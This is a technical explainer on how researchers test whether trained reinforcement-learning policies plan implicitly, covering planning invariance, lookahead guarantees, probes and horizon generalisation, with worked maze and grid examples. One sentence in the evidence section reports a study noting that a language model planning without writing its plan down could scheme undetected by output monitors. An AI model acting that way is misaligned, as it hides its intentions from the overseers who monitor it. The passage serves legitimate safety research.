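# Measuring implicit planning in learned reinforcement learning policies

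## What it means for a trained policy to plan

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Some agents contain an explicit planner, a separate procedure such as a shortest-path search or a tree search that looks ahead before the agent moves. Many others rely entirely on a trained neural network that turns observations into actions, yet some of them act as if they looked ahead. Researchers call this implicit planning, which means planning, or behaviour equivalent to it, that a trained network produces without an explicit planner. Much of the difficulty in measuring it comes from including both in the definition, because a network can behave as well as a planner without computing any plans.

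### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent is in a maze of 60 squares, with thin walls between some of them. It starts in a corner, and the exit is an opening in the outer wall. The agent's state is the square it occupies, and its four actions are steps up, down, left and right. The transition rule determines what each action does. Here, the agent moves to the next square unless a wall is in the way, in which case it stays put. In environments with randomness, the rule gives only probabilities for the next state. The reward could be −1 for every step until the agent gets out. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less, so the agent's task is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

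A policy maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy from there. With no discounting, a square 12 steps from the exit has a value of −12 under the best policy, and the next square along the route has a value of −11. Many agents learn values for pairs of state and action, so they choose a move by comparing four numbers, one for each move. These numbers reflect what happens many steps later, so the agent can act with foresight without searching beyond its own square when it chooses.

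A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal state g as input, so one network can guide the agent to any square in the maze. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the standard training method, which samples starting states and goals, runs the agent, and gives it a negative reward at every step until it reaches the goal. The paper notes that this works poorly by itself because the reward carries little information. Every run that never reaches the goal earns the same total reward, whatever the agent did. The problem is worst for distant goals, which an untrained agent seldom reaches by chance.

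### What a planner adds

Planning requires a model, which is anything that predicts the result of an action. In the maze, a map is enough. Model-based agents start with a model or learn one, while model-free agents use their experience to improve a policy or value function directly.

Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of planning by when an agent uses its model, such as a map of a maze. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model forward from its current state, picks one action, and then usually discards the calculation. The maze agent stops at each square, traces routes on the map, and takes the first step of the shortest one. In background planning, the agent uses the model to simulate experience and improve its stored value estimates for many states, including states far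 from its current one. When it has to move, it looks up the stored values. Alver and Precup count both as planning, which they define broadly as any procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. Because the improvement is measured against the model, planning with a wrong map can produce a policy that does well on the map but badly in the maze.

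The term "model-free" describes how an agent was designed, and agents differ in how much of the machinery for planning their designers build in. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) order well-known agents from most built in to least. AlphaZero, the board-game program, has the rules of the game and a hand-written tree search. MuZero keeps the hand-written search but learns its model. Thinker learns both the model and how to search with it. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, runs several rounds of internal computation before each action and has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search. The label "model-free" does not rule out that training has produced something inside the DRC that functions as a model and a search procedure.

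An explicit planner can be a small addition to a goal-conditioned policy. *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2019 method by Huang, Liu and Su that learns to estimate the distances between a set of landmark states, then searches the resulting graph for a route. The policy aims for the nearest landmark on that route, an intermediate target called a waypoint.

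Suppose the exit is 30 steps away and the planner has two landmarks to choose from. One is a gap in the north wall, 10 steps from the agent and 20 from the exit. The other is a corner to the south, 4 steps from the agent and 32 from the exit. The planner compares 10 + 20 with 4 + 32, chooses the gap, and gives it to the policy as the goal in place of the exit. When the agent reaches the gap, the planner supplies the next goal. The planner changes only the policy's goal input, not its weights.

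A planner helps a policy that is reliable over 10 steps but gets lost over 30. More generally, *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) states that decision-time planning is most effective when the policy or value function is flawed and the model is accurate. A policy that heads for the exit just as well as it heads for the gap gains nothing from the planner. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) calls this property planning invariance.

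### Two questions that sound like one

People who ask whether a policy has internalised planning may be asking a functional question or a process question. The functional question is whether the policy acts as well as it would with a planner's help. The process question is whether, when it acts, the policy forms candidate plans, evaluates their consequences and uses the result to choose an action.

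*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the DRC, argues for a functional approach, which measures planning by how an agent interacts with its environment and leaves its inner workings aside. The paper observes that most definitions of planning focus on the mechanism, explicit look-ahead, more than the effect, foresight. It then considers a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and questions whether a definition should deny that this network plans. The functional approach is sensible for anyone who only needs to know whether the agent will succeed at its task.

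Bush and colleagues want to study planning as a process, but the usual definition in reinforcement learning doesn't suit them because it presupposes an explicit model. They replace it with three conditions: the agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. They don't specify how the agent must make its predictions. They note that their definition is close to the view in classical AI, where planning is a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and to a definition from neuroscience, where planning means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

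In the maze, a policy that meets all three conditions would represent a route north and a route south in its activations, find that the southern one runs into a dead end, and go north for that reason. A network that carries a trace of its future route would fail the third condition if the trace had no effect on its movements. A network that recalls one memorised route and follows it also falls short, because it has a plan and acts on it but evaluates nothing. Bush and colleagues call their characterisation pragmatic, and it leaves borderline cases. If a network drops dead ends over several rounds of computation, observers may disagree about whether it is evaluating routes or applying a good rule about dead ends.

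A lookup table shows that the two questions can have different answers. Suppose the table has one entry for every pair of current square and goal (60 × 59 = 3,540 entries), and each entry holds a best first step. The entries could be computed by a shortest-path search over the map, with both the search and the map then discarded. An agent that reads its moves from this table takes a shortest route to every goal, and no planner can improve on that, so the answer to the functional question is yes. But the agent only fetches entries, without forming candidate routes or predicting anything, so the answer to the process question is no. The search that filled the table was planning, but it ended before the agent took a step, and Bush and colleagues deliberately exclude such background planning from their conditions.

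Conversely, a policy might search five steps ahead with a faulty internal map and get lost in half the mazes it meets. This policy would plan in the full sense of the process question, yet an explicit planner would help it a great deal. A large benefit from an added planner therefore does not show that a policy computes no plans of its own.

### When the situation is new

As long as the maze stays the same, the difference between the table and a planner hardly matters. But if the walls have 20 doors, each open or shut, there are 2²⁰ layouts, about a million, and a table that covers them all needs around 3.7 billion entries. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million steps of experience, which would be too few to visit every case. Guez and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they tested agents on puzzles with freshly generated layouts, where an agent cannot memorise a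 move for each observation.

Success in new layouts still does not prove that an agent plans. An agent that starts against the outer wall and always keeps the wall on its left will reach the exit of any layout that has a way through, without using a map or considering routes. Many learned rules of this kind, more intricate than this one, are the serious alternative to planning as an explanation of what trained networks do. A literal lookup table is mainly useful for clarifying the concepts.

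Three agents might escape a familiar maze every time, one by looking up its moves in a table for that layout, one by following the wall, and one by planning on a map at each step. If someone then shuts a door on the shortest route, the table agent pushes against the door forever because its entry for that square has not changed. The wall-follower gets out by a longer route. The planning agent takes the shortest remaining route at once if its map records the closed door. If the map is out of date, it does no better than the table agent until it corrects the map. Success rates on the old layout could not have predicted these differences, but someone who knew how each agent chose its moves, and how good the agent's predictions were, could have. This is why Bush and colleagues checked whether their agent's internal plans adapt when walls appear and vanish during a level.

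The amount of computation before each action may also limit what a policy can do in new situations. *Looped Actor* (2026), which presents a network that varies how many times it repeats a block of computation depending on the state, cites a proof by Ghugare and colleagues (2026) that, on some tasks, policies with more computation succeed and generalize to longer tasks where policies with too little fail. The proof concerns only the amount of computation, so it does not show that the extra computation has to be planning.

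The process also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of language models, that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the systems that monitor its output. An overseer could not learn from a functional test whether a model has such a hidden plan.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can address the functional question by adding an explicit planner to a trained policy and comparing success rates. They can also test behaviour without a planner, using new layouts, small training sets or extra time to compute before the first move, although a benefit from extra time also offers a hint about the process. Evidence on the process question comes mostly from inside the network. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, can show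 that something like a plan is present. Changes in the probes' outputs between rounds of computation can suggest that the network revises bad plans. Researchers test whether the plan influences behaviour through interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether behaviour changes to match.

Probe results need the most caution. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the right answers during its own training. The paper therefore treats plan information that a probe can read as weaker evidence than a demonstrated causal role. Hanna and Ameisen add a simpler objection, which is that a probe could succeed on a model that always produces the same word, or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, because its future outputs are perfectly predictable even though it does no planning.

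Their own standard requires that an internal representation of a future word cause the model to produce that word and also shape the words that lead up to it. They found a small case of this in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open language model. Given a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is", the model activates features for "accountant" before it writes the article, and those features make it favour "an" over "a". When the researchers switched such features off, the model became less likely to choose "an" where "an" was correct. In "the capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, the model may well represent Austin early, but it would write "is" in any case. Similarly, in the maze, a network's internal representation of the exit is evidence of a plan only if it also helps to select the steps on the way there.

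## What happens when a planner is added to an optimal policy

A policy that already takes the shortest route to every goal should gain nothing from a planner that supplies waypoints, because heading for a point on the shortest route is the best way to start toward the goal. Myers and colleagues formalize this intuition in a definition and a theorem. The details matter when using the definition as a test, because an optimal policy can violate it and a useless policy can satisfy it.

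### The definition

The definition applies to an environment without randomness in which the agent earns a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. A planner here is a function, PLAN, that takes the current state s and the goal g and returns a waypoint w. A goal-conditioned policy π is invariant under that planner if, for every s and g,

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g).

The agent's state is the same on both sides of the equation, and only its goal input differs. In the maze, an invariant policy assigns the same probabilities to the agent's next moves whether the goal input is the exit or the gap in the north wall.

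Myers and colleagues also give an informal version, in which a policy is invariant if it reaches distant goals about as often when given them directly as when given a series of waypoints. This version concerns success rather than single actions, and a small grid will show that a policy can satisfy one version but not the other.

### Distances, greedy policies and planners

The planner in the theorem works from a distance function d(s, g), which must be a quasimetric. This means that the distance from a state to itself is zero, the distance between two different states is positive, and a detour never makes a journey shorter:

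d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for all states s, w and g.

The last condition is the triangle inequality. Unlike an ordinary metric, a quasimetric need not be symmetric. If the maze has a ledge that the agent can jump off but not climb, the way down may take 1 step and the way back 15.

In a maze, the number of steps on the shortest route is a quasimetric. Myers and colleagues use a more general one, the successor distance. They divide the discounted time an agent can spend at the goal if it starts there by the discounted time if it starts at s, then take the logarithm. When the shortest route from s takes n steps, starting at s multiplies the discounted time by γⁿ, so the successor distance is n × log(1/γ). This is proportional to the step count, so the examples below count steps.

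Let d(s, a, g) be the distance to the goal if the agent's next action is a. In steps, it is 1 plus the distance from the square where the action takes the agent. The greedy policy picks an action that makes this number as small as possible:

π_d(a | s, g) ∈ argmin_a d(s, a, g).

The expression argmin_a stands for the set of actions that attain the minimum, which may contain several actions. If d is the true step count, every greedy policy takes shortest routes and is therefore optimal.

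The planner chooses its waypoint by the same kind of minimisation:

PLAN_d(s, g) ∈ argmin_w [d(s, w) + d(w, g)].

The planner chooses the waypoint w that minimizes d(s, w) + d(w, g), the number of steps from the current state s to w and then to the goal g. A landmark planner does the same when it chooses a gap at 10 + 20 steps over a corner at 4 + 32, but here every state is a candidate. By the triangle inequality, no waypoint can bring the sum below d(s, g), and the goal itself attains that value because d(g, g) = 0. The chosen waypoint therefore always satisfies d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g), which means that it lies on a shortest route. The agent's own square also satisfies this equation, but a policy that aims for the square it already occupies has no direction to go in, so the planner has to exclude that square.

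### The proof of Theorem 1

By Theorem 1, for every planner of this kind there is a greedy policy that uses the same distance d and is invariant under the planner. The proof takes six steps.

1. Fix a state s and a goal g, and let w be the planner's waypoint. The distance from a state is the distance after the best action, so d(s, g) = min_a d(s, a, g), and likewise for w.
2. With w as its goal input, the policy takes an action a_w that minimises d(s, a, w).
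3. Add d(w, g) to that quantity. The added term is the same for every action, so a_w also minimises d(s, a, w) + d(w, g).
4. By step 1, the smallest value of this sum is d(s, w) + d(w, g). This equals d(s, g) because w lies on a shortest route.
5. After taking a_w, the agent can go to g by way of w, and the shortest way to g cannot be longer than that. Hence d(s, a_w, g) ≤ d(s, a_w, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g).
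6. By step 1 again, no action brings the distance to g below d(s, g). So a_w minimises d(s, a, g).

The printed proof omits the inequality between steps 4 and 6. The proof shows that every best action for the waypoint w is also a best action for the goal g. The reverse does not hold, since an action can be best for the goal but bad for this waypoint. Myers and colleagues therefore choose among the equally good actions for g by having the policy take the same action it takes for w, which makes the policy both greedy and invariant.

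In the published version of the paper, Myers and colleagues connect the definition to optimal substructure, the property that makes dynamic programming work. For example, any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its endpoints.

The theorem extends to environments with randomness if goals and waypoints are probability distributions over states. The distance between two distributions is the smallest expected distance that probability must move to turn one into the other, where the quasimetric gives the distance between individual states. This is an asymmetric form of the Wasserstein distance and also obeys the triangle inequality, so the same argument applies.

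The extension is flawed, however, because a policy could count as greedy without ever moving. It defines the distance after an action as the distance to the next state plus the distance from there to the goal. An action that leaves the agent where it is adds nothing to this sum, so it ties with a step along the shortest route. The successor distance in the deterministic version avoids this problem because a wasted step makes the distance longer.

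### Ties on a small grid

Suppose an agent starts at (0,0), the bottom left corner of an open 3 × 3 grid, and the goal is at (2,2), the top right corner. The goal is 4 steps away, and there are six shortest routes, each with two moves right and two moves up. The agent's policy is to go right until it is below the goal and then go up, which is optimal.

Now suppose the planner returns the top left corner, (0,2), which is a legitimate waypoint because it is 2 steps from the start and 2 from the goal. The policy goes right when its goal input is (2,2), but it has to go up when its goal input is (0,2), because no other move brings it closer. The two actions differ, so this optimal policy is not invariant in the formal sense. Breaking ties at random does not make it invariant. A policy that goes right or up with probability ½ each is also optimal for (2,2), but for (0,2) it must go up with probability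 1. Myers and colleagues write that optimal policies are invariant under an optimal planner by definition, but this claim is too strong if invariance means equal actions.

Every square of this grid lies on some shortest route, so the planner may return any of them. Reaching (0,1) or (0,2) requires a first move up, reaching (1,0) or (2,0) requires a first move right, and the other four squares besides the start allow either. If one planner returns (0,2) and another returns (2,0), no single policy can be invariant under both, since its first move towards (2,2) would have to be both up and right. The suitable policy that Theorem 1 guarantees for each planner therefore cannot be the same for all planners.

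The planner changes the policy's route but not its length. Without the planner, the policy goes right, right, up, up. With it, the policy goes up, up to the waypoint and then right, right to the goal, which also takes 4 steps. In general, with a correct planner, an optimal policy reaches the waypoint in d(s, w) steps and the goal after a further d(w, g), for a total of d(s, g). The planner therefore changes neither the success rate of an optimal policy nor the length of its routes, however the policy breaks ties.

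Myers and colleagues accept that the actions need not match. Their experiments compare performance, and they also offer a weaker condition on distances. As printed, that condition equates the distance to the goal after the action chosen for the goal with the distance to the waypoint after the action chosen for the waypoint. On the grid these numbers are 4 and 2, so the printed condition fails here as well. It works if both sides refer to the goal:

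d(s, a_g, g) = d(s, a_w, g),

where a_g is the action the policy takes for the goal and a_w the one it takes for the waypoint. On the grid, both sides equal 4. A researcher who compares actions directly would count harmless ties as failures, and should instead check whether the action for the waypoint is among the best actions for the goal.

### Invariant policies that are not optimal

An optimal policy must be invariant to planning, provided that invariance means unchanged performance and the planner is correct. Myers and colleagues point out that invariance does not guarantee optimality. A policy that always goes left ignores its goal input, so it is invariant under every planner, but it rarely reaches its goal. A random policy is invariant for the same reason.

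A policy that does use its goal input can also be invariant and wrong, because the proof of Theorem 1 does not require d to match the real maze. Suppose someone shuts a door, and d still gives 12 steps for a route through it when the shortest open route takes 20. A policy that is greedy for d walks to the door and gets stuck. Adding a planner that uses the same d doesn't help, because its waypoints lie on the same blocked route. A planner with the same errors as the policy cannot reveal them, so the comparison is informative about the policy only if the planner has better distances, for example from an accurate map.

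The definition doesn't require the planner to be good either, as Myers and colleagues note. If the planner always returns the goal itself, the equation becomes π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, g), and every policy is invariant. This trivial planner even belongs to the class covered by Theorem 1, because d(s, g) + d(g, g) = d(s, g). A planner whose waypoints are 29 steps along a 30-step route helps little more, since the policy still has to navigate nearly the whole distance by itself.

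A bad planner can also make an optimal policy look worse than it is. In the maze where the exit is 30 steps away, a planner that sends the agent to the southern corner lengthens the route to 4 + 32 = 36 steps. If each run ends after 32 steps, an optimal policy succeeds without the planner and fails with it. A claim that a policy is planning-invariant therefore means little without a description of the planner, including how good its routes are and how far away it places its waypoints.

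### Lookahead with an exact model

Another kind of planner uses a model to look one or more steps ahead, as in decision-time planning, and does not change the goal input. It works with any reward, so it can test policies that have no goal input. It needs a value for each state where the simulation stops, and in the usual theory this value comes from the policy's own value function, v_π(s). We assume for now that the model and these values are exact.

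One-step lookahead computes q_π(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a once and following π afterwards, and chooses the action with the highest result. The relevant guarantee is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. In the form that *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) reproduces, it covers any two deterministic policies π and π′. If

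q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s,

then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state, and a strict inequality in some state in the condition gives a strict improvement there. To see why, let the agent follow π′ for one step and π from then on. By assumption, it does at least as well as with π alone. The same applies in the next state, so it can follow π′ for a second step without loss, then a third, and so on until π′ has replaced π entirely.

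*Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (Flemming, 2024) gives a full proof and adds the consequence that matters most for testing. When the discount factor γ is below 1, a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to its own action values. If one-step lookahead finds no better action in any state, the policy's values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, meaning each state's value equals the value of its best action. When γ < 1, that equation has only one solution, the value function of an optimal policy.

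Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for deeper lookahead. Their planner looks h steps ahead and maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h v_π(s_h).

The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again from the next state. The resulting policy is at least as good as π in every state, and better in at least one unless π is already optimal.

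The proof uses two operations on value functions. T^π v is the expected result of following π for one step and then collecting v, and T v is the expected result of taking the best available action for one step and then collecting v. Applying T^π to v_π gives v_π, and the best action does at least as well as π, so v_π = T^π v_π ≤ T v_π. Repeating this h times gives v_π ≤ T^h v_π, where the right-hand side is the value of the best h-step plan. The lookahead policy π′ takes the first step of that plan, so T^h v_π = T^π′ T^(h−1) v_π. Another step of optimisation cannot lower the value, so T^(h−1) v_π ≤ T^h v_π. Repeatedly substituting one relation into the other puts more steps of π′ at the front, and in the limit the right-hand side becomes v_π′. Equality everywhere would require v_π = T v_π, which is the Bellman optimality equation.

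### Why lookahead is the stricter test

In the earlier 3 × 3 grid example, the policy always goes left. The reward is 1 for reaching (2,2), where the run ends, and γ is 0.9. The policy never reaches the goal from any of the other eight squares, so its value is 0 in all of them. Adding waypoints doesn't change these values because the policy ignores them. One-step lookahead finds the goal from the two squares next to it, and this improvement proves that the policy is not optimal.

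But the guarantee depends on checking every state. In the other six squares, one-step lookahead gives all moves the same value, so a planner that breaks ties in favor of the policy's move gains nothing there. Two-step lookahead improves on the policy in five of the eight squares, three-step lookahead in seven, and four-step lookahead in all eight. Someone who started every run at (0,0) and looked three steps ahead would find no benefit from planning and might conclude that this very poor policy was optimal.

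A policy that gains little from an added planner could also still be far from optimal, especially if the planner looks only a few steps ahead. Efroni and colleagues show that h-step lookahead multiplies the policy's largest shortfall from the optimal value by at most γ^h. So if the gain is at most x in every state, the policy falls short of optimal by at most x / (1 − γ^h). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100x for one step of lookahead, about 10.5x for ten steps and about 2.5x for fifty.

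The two kinds of planner also detect different faults. Suppose a policy follows a shortest path to any square, except that it stands still with probability 0.1 at each step. Its journeys take about 11% longer than necessary with or without waypoints, so a waypoint planner doesn't detect the fault. Lookahead detects it immediately because moving is better than standing still. Whether a policy "acts as well as it would with a planner's help" therefore depends on which planner is used. Waypoints mainly test whether the policy handles distant goals as well as near ones, while lookahead tests whether any of its choices could be better.

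Adding lookahead to an optimal policy can make it fail, even with a perfect model and perfect values. Flemming gives the example of a three-cell corridor with no discounting, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the rightmost cell. The optimal policy always goes right, but under that policy moving left is also worth 1, because the agent can still go right later. A lookahead planner that breaks ties arbitrarily may therefore step back and forth forever and earn nothing. A discount factor of 0.9 removes the problem, because going right from the middle cell is then worth 1 and going left is worth 0.81. A penalty for every step would also remove it.

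The agent must also follow the planner all the time. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that takes the planner's action with probability α and the original policy's action otherwise. With one-step lookahead, the agent is guaranteed to do no worse than the original policy for any α above 0. With lookahead of two or more steps, only α = 1 guarantees this in every environment. In the paper's tightrope example, the original policy never steps onto the rope and earns 0, whereas the planner's policy walks straight across. An agent that mixes the two sometimes steps onto the rope and then hesitates, which makes it fall. The mixture does not improve on staying off the rope once the size of the penalty for falling exceeds α/(1 − α), which is 1 when α = 0.5 and 9 when α = 0.9.

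The difference arises because one-step lookahead assumes the original policy will take over after the next move, so each change is safe by itself. A multi-step plan assumes the planner will still be choosing moves when the difficult part arrives. If researchers use search for only some of an agent's moves and performance drops, the cause may be half-executed plans rather than a bad model.

In practice, the values and often the model are learned and contain errors, so the guarantees above no longer hold exactly. If search doesn't improve the policy, the policy may already be good, or the search may be too shallow or its values too inaccurate to find anything better.

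### When distances and waypoints are only roughly right

Theorem 1 also assumes that the policy and the planner share one distance function and that the waypoint lies exactly on a shortest route. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when both assumptions hold only approximately, for a particular kind of policy. Their policy receives a direction and the learned distance to the goal instead of the goal's coordinates. In their analysis, the direction is the one in which the learned distance falls fastest. It leads towards a previously visited waypoint z during training and towards the final goal g afterwards. If the two directions agree, the switch from waypoints to goals should matter less.

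Let d* be the true distance, in the sense of the lowest possible cost of getting from one state to another. The waypoint may lie slightly off the best route, so that going by way of z costs up to ε more than going directly. The learned distance may differ from d* by up to δ. The bound is then

‖direction to z − direction to g‖ ≤ (8√(2Lδ) + 2√(2Lε)) / m.

Both directions have length 1, so the left-hand side ranges from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they are opposite. L limits how sharply the slope of the distance can change from place to place, and m is a lower limit on the steepness of the true distance at the agent's current state. The bound is 0 when the distances and the waypoint are exact.

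The square roots make the bound loose for errors of realistic size. If L = m = 1 and both errors are 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.41, so the two directions could be at right angles. To guarantee that they are within about 6 degrees of each other, both errors would have to be about 0.00005. The bound therefore shows that the disagreement vanishes as the errors shrink, but it guarantees little about any given trained network.

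It also depends on demanding assumptions:

- Time is continuous, nothing is random, and the agent moves only through its own actions, without drift from forces such as gravity.
- The cost of an action grows with the square of its size.
- The distance functions are smooth near the current state. This excludes ties of the kind found on the grid, since two equally short ways around a pillar put a kink in the distance at the point where the agent has to choose.
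- The waypoint is close to a best route. Swaminathan and colleagues assume this and do not prove that their method of selecting waypoints achieves it.

Several of their test environments involve drift. They note that, even with drift, an optimal policy takes the same action for the goal as for a waypoint exactly on the best route, but they leave a bound for approximate waypoints to future work. The cost assumption also needs to change. If the only cost is the square of the agent's effort, moving at half speed takes twice as long but has a quarter of the cost per second, so the total cost halves. The agent could then reach any goal at almost zero cost by moving slowly enough, and the true distance would have no slope for m to measure. Adding a fixed cost per second solves this.

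More importantly, the bound covers only the direction. The policy also receives the distance, and a waypoint halfway to the goal is half as far away. A policy that reacts strongly to distance could therefore behave differently when given the waypoint instead of the goal, even if the directions matched perfectly.

Experiments by Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that such differences matter in trained networks. They also trained a version of the agent that receives the waypoint's coordinates during training and the final goal's coordinates afterwards. In tasks where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, this version often did worse than a standard agent that aimed for the final goal throughout, while the version with directions did better than both. They attribute the poor results to the mismatch between the waypoints the policy saw in training and the goals it received later. Training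 on waypoints evidently did not teach that policy to respond to a distant goal as it would to a waypoint on the way there.

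## From planning invariance to reaching distant goals

Goal-conditioned policies would need far less training if they could learn to reach distant goals by training only on nearby ones. This ability is called horizon generalisation, and Myers and colleagues argue that planning invariance can produce it. If a planning-invariant policy moves correctly towards a waypoint on the route to a goal, it also moves correctly towards the goal.

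### The doubling argument

Theorem 2 of the paper concerns a policy that is greedy for a quasimetric d. If the policy is optimal for every start and goal with d(s, g) < c, for some c above 0, then it is optimal for every start and goal. The proof works by induction and doubles the distance each time:

1. Assume that the policy is optimal for all pairs closer than some distance D. At the beginning, D = c.
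2. Take a goal g less than 2D from the state s, and a waypoint w that lies on a shortest route to g and is less than D from s.
3. By the assumption, the policy's action for w is a best action for w.
4. By Theorem 1, the same action is also a best action for g, and an invariant policy takes it when its goal input is g.
5. The action brings the agent closer to g, so the same reasoning applies in the next state, and so on until the agent arrives. The policy is therefore optimal for all pairs closer than 2D.

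Suppose the maze policy is optimal for every goal up to 10 steps away. The induction extends this to 20 steps, then 40, then 80, which is longer than any shortest route in a maze of 60 squares. If the distances are exact, the doubling is not strictly necessary, because a waypoint within 10 steps gives the right first move towards a goal at any distance. The doubling is useful when each extension introduces some error, because the number of doublings then determines how much error builds up.

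Myers and colleagues also describe the argument in terms of the network's internal representations, which would be similar for tasks of length n, 2n and 4n if the policy were invariant. But the proof covers only actions. In a footnote to the conference version, they call the proof's construction a degenerate case in which the internal representation is the action itself. A lookup table could satisfy the theorem, so horizon generalisation does not show that a policy computes plans.

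### Short trips must work everywhere

The induction starts from the strong assumption that the policy reaches all nearby goals from all starting states. Suppose a single doorway joins two halves of the maze, with 30 squares each, and the policy never gets through it. Every trip between the halves then fails, with or without waypoints, and these trips make up 1,800 of the 3,540 start-goal pairs. Myers and colleagues point out that in practice the assumption requires training data that covers the whole environment. Their theorem applies to new combinations of familiar states and does not extend to states the agent has never visited.

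Without planning invariance, a policy that is optimal for nearby goals can still fail to reach more distant ones, as Remark 3 in the paper shows. The construction starts with a policy that is optimal for all goals up to H steps away and changes it only for one start and goal that are H + 1 steps apart, so that it takes a wrong action there. The new policy is still optimal up to H steps but fails at H + 1.

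A general policy can do this because its response to one goal need not be related to its response to another. With H = 10, the altered policy might walk into a wall whenever the exit is 11 steps away, yet easily reach that exit if a planner first gave it a waypoint 5 steps along the route. The remark does not imply that every policy violating the formal definition fails on long trips, since the violation may be only a harmless tie, as on the 3 × 3 grid.

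### A distance that stops at three

A small example, which does not come from the paper, shows that the doubling argument needs one more assumption. Ten states, numbered 0 to 9, lie on a line. The agent can step left or right, and it stays put if it steps off an end. Training has produced the distance

d(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 3).

This function is correct for states up to 3 steps apart and gives 3 for all other pairs. It obeys the triangle inequality and is symmetric, so it is an ordinary metric. A greedy policy that uses it takes the shortest route to any goal at most 3 steps away.

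With the agent at 0 and the goal at 9, a step right leads to state 1 and a step left leaves the agent at 0. Both states have a learned distance of 3 from the goal, so the two actions tie. If the policy breaks ties in favour of left, the agent never reaches the goal. If it breaks them at random, the agent moves randomly until it comes within 3 steps of the goal, and the trip takes 45 steps on average instead of 9.

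The planner does not help, since for waypoints w from 0 to 9 the sum d(0, w) + d(w, 9) is 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3. Only the agent's own state and the goal minimize this sum, so the planner returns the goal and the policy is trivially invariant. The policy is thus optimal for nearby goals from every state and invariant under the planner, but it fails to reach a distant goal.

The induction fails at step 2. The printed proof assumes that the states within 2D of s are exactly those that two hops shorter than D can reach. In the example, with D = 3, all ten states are within a learned distance of 6, but two such hops from state 0 get no further than state 4. State 9 counts as less than 2D away because its learned distance is only 3, yet no state closer than 3, other than the agent's own, lies on a shortest route to it as d measures it.

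The missing assumption is that every long distance equals the cost of the cheapest chain of short hops:

d(s, g) = min [d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(x_(k−1), x_k)],

where the chain starts at x₀ = s and ends at x_k = g, and every hop is shorter than c. The triangle inequality supplies only half of this equation. It prevents a long distance from exceeding the cost of a chain, but not from falling below it. Here the cheapest chain from 0 to 9 costs 9, and the learned distance is 3.

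Myers and colleagues state Theorem 2 for "any quasimetric", which is too broad, but their definition of a greedy policy excludes the example because it requires the successor distance. When nothing is random, that distance follows the true step count, so it automatically equals the length of the shortest chain. But a policy that is greedy for the true distance is already optimal for every goal, so the theorem's assumption about nearby goals is unnecessary. The argument is more useful as a guide to learning distances. It requires short distances to be accurate and a training method that makes each long distance equal the length of the shortest chain of short ones.

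### Pulling states apart

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) propose such a method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*. QRL uses a network whose output always obeys the triangle inequality. It trains the network to make the average distance between states as large as possible while keeping the distance from each state to the next state in the data no greater than the cost of that step.

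They compare this to two objects joined by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut and stops them at a distance equal to its length. Similarly, the triangle inequality keeps d(s, g) from exceeding the cost of any route, and maximisation raises it until it equals the cost of the cheapest one. The truncated distance satisfies the restriction but is not the maximum. It averages about 2.42 over all pairs of different states, while the true distance also satisfies the restriction and averages about 3.67.

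Wang and colleagues prove that their method recovers the optimal distances exactly if the environment is deterministic, the data cover it sufficiently and the optimisation can choose from all quasimetrics. They also prove that every quasimetric is the correct distance in some environment. The truncated distance, for instance, would be correct if the agent could also jump from any state to any other at a cost of 3. The triangle inequality alone is therefore not enough to identify the environment. This problem also arises outside toy examples. Wang and colleagues note that a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues represents the cost of single steps exactly but sets the distance between all non-adjacent states to 2, so it cannot learn optimal values.

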